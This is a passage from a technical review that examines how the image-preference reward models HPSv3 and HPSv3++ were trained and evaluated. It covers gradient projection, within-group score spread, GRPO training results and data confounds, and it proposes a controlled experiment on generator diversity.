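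They made this comparison by eye. The supplement shows images for ten prompts and points to four examples of HPSv2's ornaments, but gives no count from a larger sample. The paper's human study tested image selection instead of training, and images chosen with HPSv3 beat those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time.

Even a careful count of ornaments could not show that the data made the difference, because HPSv3 also has a different backbone and loss from HPSv2. Using the same number of iterations is also a weak control, because if HPSv3 changed the generator less in 300 iterations, that alone would leave its images with fewer ornaments. The runs also provide little evidence of how HPSv3 handles a new generator, because HPDv3 includes 18,596 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator used here.

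### Learning from a strong generator without forgetting older ones

*HPSv3++* trains a reward model in two stages, starting from a version of HPSv3 with the newer Qwen3-VL backbone. The first stage uses 191,466 pairs from HPDv3++, all made by the strong generator Qwen-Image. Training only on these pairs could damage what the model had learned from HPDv3, so each step also checks a batch of HPDv3 pairs.

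The check compares two gradients, which are lists showing how the loss would respond to a change in each of the network's weights. Let g_new be the gradient from the new pairs and g_ref the gradient from the old ones. If their inner product is positive, a step that improves the network on the new pairs also improves it on the old ones, and training takes that step. Otherwise, it removes the conflicting part:

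g_proj = g_new − ((g_new · g_ref) / ‖g_ref‖²) × g_ref

Suppose a network had only two weights, with g_new = (−2, 3) and g_ref = (1, 0). The inner product is −2, so a step based on g_new would make the network worse on the old pairs. The formula gives (0, 3), which changes only the second weight. This protection is approximate because it holds only for small steps and for the old pairs in the current batch.

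The table shows accuracy, in percent, on HPDv3 and on the two kinds of label in HPDv3++.

| Reward model | HPDv3 | HPDv3++, looks | HPDv3++, fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 with Qwen2-VL | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 with Qwen3-VL | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After stage 1 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After stage 2 | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

Stage 1 worked largely as intended. It lowered the score on HPDv3 by 1.1 percentage points and raised the scores for looks by 7.5 points and for fit to the prompt by 12.4. Compared with the original HPSv3, however, the gain on looks is only 0.2 points.

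The original HPSv3 has an advantage on the HPDv3++ tests because it helped to filter the labels, and the filter removed only labels that HPSv3 would have got wrong. If the filter accounts for all the removed pairs, HPSv3 agreed with only about 53% of the original labels for looks and 48% of those for fit to the prompt. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since the team also removed duplicates and faulty prompts. Even so, HPSv3's accuracy may have been close to chance on many pairs of Qwen-Image pictures. Careless labels could partly explain this, but wide-spectrum data may also do little to prepare a reward model for comparing two images from the same strong generator.

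### Telling the reward model about the generator

In stage 2, the score also depends on two conditions:

r = f(E(image, prompt), c, t)

The backbone E and the scoring head f work as before. The generator's strength is c, and its training progress on a scale from 0 to 1 is t. A small network, the Capability Encoder, estimates c from the images, while the developer supplies t. Both values rescale and shift the features inside the scoring head, so the same image can get a different score late in training than early on.

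Stage 2 uses 111,650 image pairs labelled for looks and 53,742 groups of images without human labels. About two-thirds of the groups come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image, which generated images from the same prompts. The rest come from SDXL and FLUX.1-dev at six points during GRPO training, which used the stage 1 model as the reward.

The groups of images generated during GRPO training add variety that the datasets described earlier lack, because they contain what a generator produces while it is learning to raise a score. But without human labels, the network cannot learn from them which images are real improvements and which score well only because of the stage 1 model's mistakes.

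One term in the stage 2 loss widens the within-group spread s, which is the standard deviation of the scores for several images made from one prompt:

loss = −log(1 + s)

Because of the logarithm, each further increase in spread lowers the loss by less. Raising s from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.41, while raising it from 5 to 6 lowers it by 0.15. Another term sets the target spread to 1 + 0.4t times the spread under the stage 1 model, so the target is 40% above the stage 1 spread at the end of training. Other terms rank images from different generators and encourage a larger relative increase in spread for strong generators and late training steps.

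### Does a wider spread mean better judgement?

*HPSv3++* treats within-group spread as a sign of how well a reward model can tell images apart. After stage 1, the average spread doubled from 2.79 to 5.63 on Qwen-Image, which was new to the model. It barely changed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was familiar, going from 3.53 to 3.65.

This fits the idea that spread is lower on unfamiliar images, but the evidence comes from only two generators. A low spread can also be correct if a strong generator's images are all about equally good. The increase after stage 1 is unsurprising either way, because stage 1 trained on Qwen-Image pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the scores of winners and losers apart.

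In a separate test, the team trained the reward model on new unlabelled images to make the spread as wide as possible. Its accuracy at predicting people's choices on HPDv3 stayed at about 77.5% over 3,000 steps. Training it to make the spread as narrow as possible lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

Another reason to doubt the value of a wider spread is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so stretching every score equally doesn't change what the generator learns. Multiplying all scores by 1.4, for example, would raise the predicted preference for a one-point gap from 73% to 80% but leave every ranking and every advantage unchanged.

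A wider spread of scores helps only if better images also rise relative to worse ones, for example if an image with a malformed hand drops below two with normal hands. The spread term can't ensure this, because it lowers the loss just as much when the network exaggerates a colour difference that nobody cares about.

The team also tested the conditions by scoring the same images with different values of t. As t rose from 0 to 1, the average spread of the scores increased from 0.72 to 1.05 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.99 to 1.21 for Qwen-Image. This confirms that the network learned to widen its scores when t is high, as it was trained to do, but it does not show that the network scores the images better.

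The change in spread during a training run is harder to interpret. As the generator's images became more alike, HPSv3's spread fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while HPSv3++'s rose from 1.23 to 2.67. Scores should move closer together as images become more similar, so the fall is not necessarily a loss of discrimination, though *HPSv3++* presents it as one. The 40% target alone can't explain so large a rise. The rise could mean that HPSv3++ detects finer differences, or that its errors grow as the images become less like its training data. Human choices between images from late in the run would help distinguish these explanations.

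### Has stage 2 learned to recognise strong generators?

Stage 2 raised accuracy on HPDv3 by 10.2 points, whereas widening the spread alone had not raised it. The gain plausibly comes from the ranking term, which uses only pairs of images from different generators. Since these pairs have no human labels, the winner is presumably the image from the stronger generator. Training also teaches the Capability Encoder to predict each group's condition values. The network could therefore learn to recognise a strong generator's style and score its images higher. That would work well on HPDv3, where most pairs compare different generators.

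Results on ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic fit this suspicion. The image pairs in both datasets come mainly from Stable Diffusion and its close relatives, so recognising the generator should help less. HPSv3++ scores 66.0% on ImageReward and 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic, slightly below HPSv3's 66.8% and 72.8%. But human disagreement may leave little room for improvement on these tests, and the new training stages did not use either dataset.

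The results on HPDv3++ suggest otherwise. Every image in that test comes from Qwen-Image, so recognising the generator doesn't help, yet stage 2 gained 4.4 points on looks and 8.3 on fit to the prompt. The second gain is surprising because stage 2 had no labels for fit to the prompt. Better general judgement could explain it, but so could overlap between training and test data. HPDv3++ has about 212,000 pairs from 185,000 prompts, which means many prompts have both kinds of label. A pair might appear in training labelled for looks and in the test labelled for fit to the prompt.

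Tests of the Capability Encoder also count against a simple version of the suspicion, that recognising generators is enough to predict preferences accurately. An encoder trained to identify the source generator and then frozen reached 77.8% accuracy on HPDv3. Letting it keep learning raised accuracy to 81.8%, and starting it from random weights instead gave the full 86.7%.

Training a version without the ranking term would help resolve the question, as would measuring the accuracy of HPSv3++ on HPDv3 pairs in which people preferred the weaker generator's image. A model that relied on recognising generators would do badly on those pairs.

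### HPSv3 and HPSv3++ as training rewards

The HPSv3++ team trained Qwen-Image, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL twice each with Flow-GRPO, once with HPSv3 as the reward and once with HPSv3++. Both runs for each generator used the same settings, with eight images per prompt. The table shows four automatic measures before training and after 500 steps. CLIPScore compares the embeddings of the image and the prompt, while GenEval checks whether the image contains the right objects.

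| Generator | Training reward | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | None | 0.288 | 5.89 | 0.281 | 0.947 |
| | HPSv3 | 0.305 | 5.99 | 0.276 | 0.970 |
| | HPSv3++ | 0.315 | 6.07 | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 0.277 | 6.00 | 0.271 | 0.870 |
| | HPSv3 | 0.329 | 6.51 | 0.263 | 0.825 |
| | HPSv3++ | 0.327 | 6.41 | 0.246 | 0.903 |
| SDXL | None | 0.288 (doubtful) | 5.89 (doubtful) | 0.281 (doubtful) | 0.869 |
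| | HPSv3 | 0.275 | 6.18 | 0.293 | 0.803 |
| | HPSv3++ | 0.281 | 6.20 | 0.293 | 0.831 |

HPSv3++ has its clearest advantage over HPSv3 on FLUX.1-dev. When the model was trained with HPSv3, its GenEval score rose to 0.893 at step 200 and then fell below its starting value. With HPSv3++, the score reached 0.908 at step 400 and was still 0.903 at step 500. This is consistent with HPSv3++ being harder to exploit.

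CLIPScore gives the opposite result. It fell from 0.271 to 0.246 with HPSv3++, but only to 0.263 with HPSv3, and HPSv3++ also did worse on this measure with Qwen-Image. The images may contain the right objects but lose other things the prompt asks for, such as a style or mood. Or the score may have fallen because the images' appearance changed in ways that have little to do with the prompt. People could settle this by rating how well the images match the prompt separately from how good they look.

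SDXL's starting values for HPSv2, aesthetic score and CLIPScore match Qwen-Image's to the last published digit. This is probably a copying error, because two such different generators are very unlikely to have identical averages on all three. The two trained versions of SDXL can still be compared with each other, but only GenEval can be used to measure change from the starting values. SDXL's GenEval score fell with both rewards, but less with HPSv3++.

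The GenEval scores also seem to be based on a different scale or set of prompts from those in other papers. Chen and colleagues measured 0.66 for the original FLUX.1-dev, but the table here lists 0.870, with SDXL's starting score almost the same. It is therefore safer to compare scores within the table than with those from other studies.

The best evidence for HPSv3++ as a reward is a human comparison of images from the two trained versions of Qwen-Image. Twelve annotators judged the images on 100 prompts for both fit to the prompt and overall quality, and chose the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. Even if each prompt counts as only one independent observation, the 95% interval is about 69% to 86%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

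This result may not hold for other generators, because HPSv3++ had trained on human choices between Qwen-Image pictures, HPSv3 had not, and the study did not repeat the comparison with another generator. The study also left out the original Qwen-Image, so it does not show whether people preferred either trained version to the original. The published examples come from step 300, when the HPSv3++ run had its largest lead on the HPSv2 score. Its GenEval score also peaked at that step, at 0.976, and had fallen slightly below that of the HPSv3 run by step 500.

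Training settings also affect how different the rewards look. *HPSv3++* reports that aggressive training makes both rewards easier to exploit, while more cautious settings make their images hard to tell apart. The team considered its chosen settings better at exposing the differences. A developer who trains cautiously might therefore gain little from switching rewards.

None of the published measures from these runs tracks how much images for the same prompt vary. The spread of reward scores within a group does not measure this variety, because a reward model can give very different scores to nearly identical images.

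### Cross-generator or same-generator pairs?

HPDv3's annotators mainly compared images from different generators. These pairs cover a wide range of quality and tend to have clearer winners, which makes the labels more reliable. They are also the natural choice for a reward model that will rank generators. A generator's images change as it is trained, so a reward model trained on many kinds of image may be better at scoring the later ones.

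A reward model trained on pairs of images from different generators may learn to reward one generator's visual signature. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B because its anatomy is better, and A also gives skin a waxy shine. The reward model can predict many of these choices from the shine alone. In GRPO, all the images come from one generator, but some will still have more shine than others, and training will reinforce those.

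A study of language models shows how strong such shortcuts can be. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined datasets in which the preferred answer always comes from one model and the rejected answer from another. If the first model uses a feature, such as bullet points, with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

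accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|

For example, if one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 20%, a classifier that looks only for bullet points is right 75% of the time. Collecting more answers from the same two models does not weaken this shortcut, but drawing answers from more models can, because the model that uses more bullet points will then sometimes write the rejected answer.

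Curci and colleagues tested this by drawing answers from nine models without adding a judge. Using nine models instead of a single pair raised the average benchmark gain from 0.55 to 1.45 percentage points for one trained model, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third. A fourth did not benefit. These gains were all well below those from a dataset in which a judge had ranked the answers.

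The text experiment is only an analogy for image rewards. Its labels depended entirely on which model wrote each response, while people comparing images can choose the weaker generator's picture whenever it is better. Curci and colleagues also trained language models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The closest parallel is the ranking term in HPSv3++, if it always counts the stronger generator's image as the winner. That term uses only three generators, so their signatures could predict the winner very well.

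Same-generator pairs remove this shortcut because both images carry the same signature. They also match the comparisons GRPO makes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs can mislead if those pairs differ substantially from the outputs of the model being trained. By that argument, developers should test a reward model on several images from the generator they plan to train. HPSv3's apparent weakness on Qwen-Image pairs would also be more worrying than its HPDv3 results suggest.

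But HPDv3++ only partly matches how GRPO uses a reward model. According to its appendix, annotators picked the best and worst of six images and discarded groups they could not separate. The reward model therefore learns mostly from the clearest contrasts, while GRPO also depends on the order of the images in between. The dataset also covers only one generator, Qwen-Image, so it has no examples of faults that Qwen-Image never produces.

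A dataset could avoid the choice by including same-generator pairs from many generators. HPSv3's training mixture already contains some same-generator pairs, because about a tenth of its pairs come from selections made by Midjourney users. No published run shows the effect of making that share much larger.

Another option is to keep the image and change the prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, mixed ordinary preference pairs with pairs that show one image with a correct and an incorrect description. Both sides of these pairs have the same colours, style and flaws, so the reward model has to learn which description fits. In training runs, the resulting reward model improved GenEval results by an average of 5.5% and outperformed HPSv3, which had trained on six times as many preference pairs. This suggests the kind of comparison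 can matter more than the number of pairs, but the experiment doesn't test a wider range of generators.

Su and colleagues also argue that preference training damages a backbone's ability to understand images. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can tell who is doing what to whom, HPSv3 chose the right description 66.9% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, which compares scores for two different prompts. HPSv3's training lets all the scores for a prompt shift by an arbitrary constant, so the wrong description may win because its constant is higher. Su and colleagues also treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's backbone, whereas Ma and colleagues report using the older Qwen2-VL.

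Training on pairs of images generated from different prompts may have a second benefit, because it gives the network direct evidence about how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another.

### The size of the reward model

A larger reward model might resist exploitation better even with the same data. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Each model is asked whether a new image is better than a reference image, and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes". The reference is the best of several images that the generator produced before training.

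Larger reward models led to better images, and their scores still varied more late in training. Wu, Gao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the generator's output stayed diverse and that the larger models resisted reward hacking. They also compared two designs with 2 billion parameters. The one that answers "yes" or "no" kept more variation in its scores than the one with a conventional scoring head.

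The improvement in image quality makes model size a serious alternative to data diversity as an explanation for HPSv3's results, since HPSv3 has a much larger backbone than HPSv2. The evidence about variety is weaker, because *RewardDance* infers variety from the variation in scores. If a model gives every image a 0.99 probability of beating its reference, the scores hardly vary, however different the images are. A larger model that gave the same images less extreme probabilities would produce more varied scores.

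Spread can matter in *RewardDance*, though, because it trains the generator by following the gradient of the reward. GRPO divides by a group's standard deviation, so uniform stretching has no effect there, but *RewardDance* does not. When probabilities are very close to 1, their gradient is small and the generator has little left to learn from. A wider spread may therefore help training to continue.

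Size is a less likely explanation for the difference between HPSv3 and HPSv3++, whose backbones have seven and eight billion parameters. Moving to the newer backbone raised accuracy on HPDv3 by only 0.7 points and lowered it on HPDv3++. The new pairs, the two conditions and the unlabelled images are more likely causes, but the training runs tested them only together.

### The experiment that is missing

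A direct test would train several reward models that differ along one axis of diversity and then use each to train the same generator. To test generator diversity, one reward model could learn from image pairs made by two generators, another from five and another from twelve. All three would need the same backbone, loss, prompts, number of pairs and number of annotators per pair.

The range of image quality would also have to stay the same across datasets. Adding generators usually adds both weaker and stronger images, so without this control, the effect of generator diversity couldn't be separated from the effect of quality range. The two generators in the narrowest dataset should be about as far apart in quality as the best and worst of the twelve. The share of same-generator pairs should also stay fixed, and a separate experiment could vary it.

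The reward models would be fairly easy to build. HPDv3 already contains images from more than twelve generators, and the first stage of HPSv3++ took about two hours on eight GPUs. Ma and colleagues already had four networks from their dataset ablation. Using each of them as a reward would have been much more informative than comparing HPSv3 with HPSv2, even though the four differ in the amount of training data as well as its variety. Only the network trained on the full mixture has been used as a reward in published training runs.

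The prompts used to train the generator also need to stay fixed, because changing them alone can change the result. When Ban and colleagues used 100,000 unfiltered prompts instead of 10,000 filtered ones with the same reward, the generator's win rate was 3.6 points lower. The larger set was probably more varied, but it also contained vague prompts and requests to edit images that the generator could not see.

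Researchers would need to train the generator several times with each reward model, since a single run can go well or badly by chance. They should compare the resulting generators after they have moved equally far from the original, as well as after equal numbers of steps. Blind human comparisons would show whether the images had improved. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 780 independent comparisons, many more than the 100 prompts in the HPSv3++ study. In the same runs, researchers should measure variety among images for one prompt and include a generator whose images were not in any of the reward models' training data.
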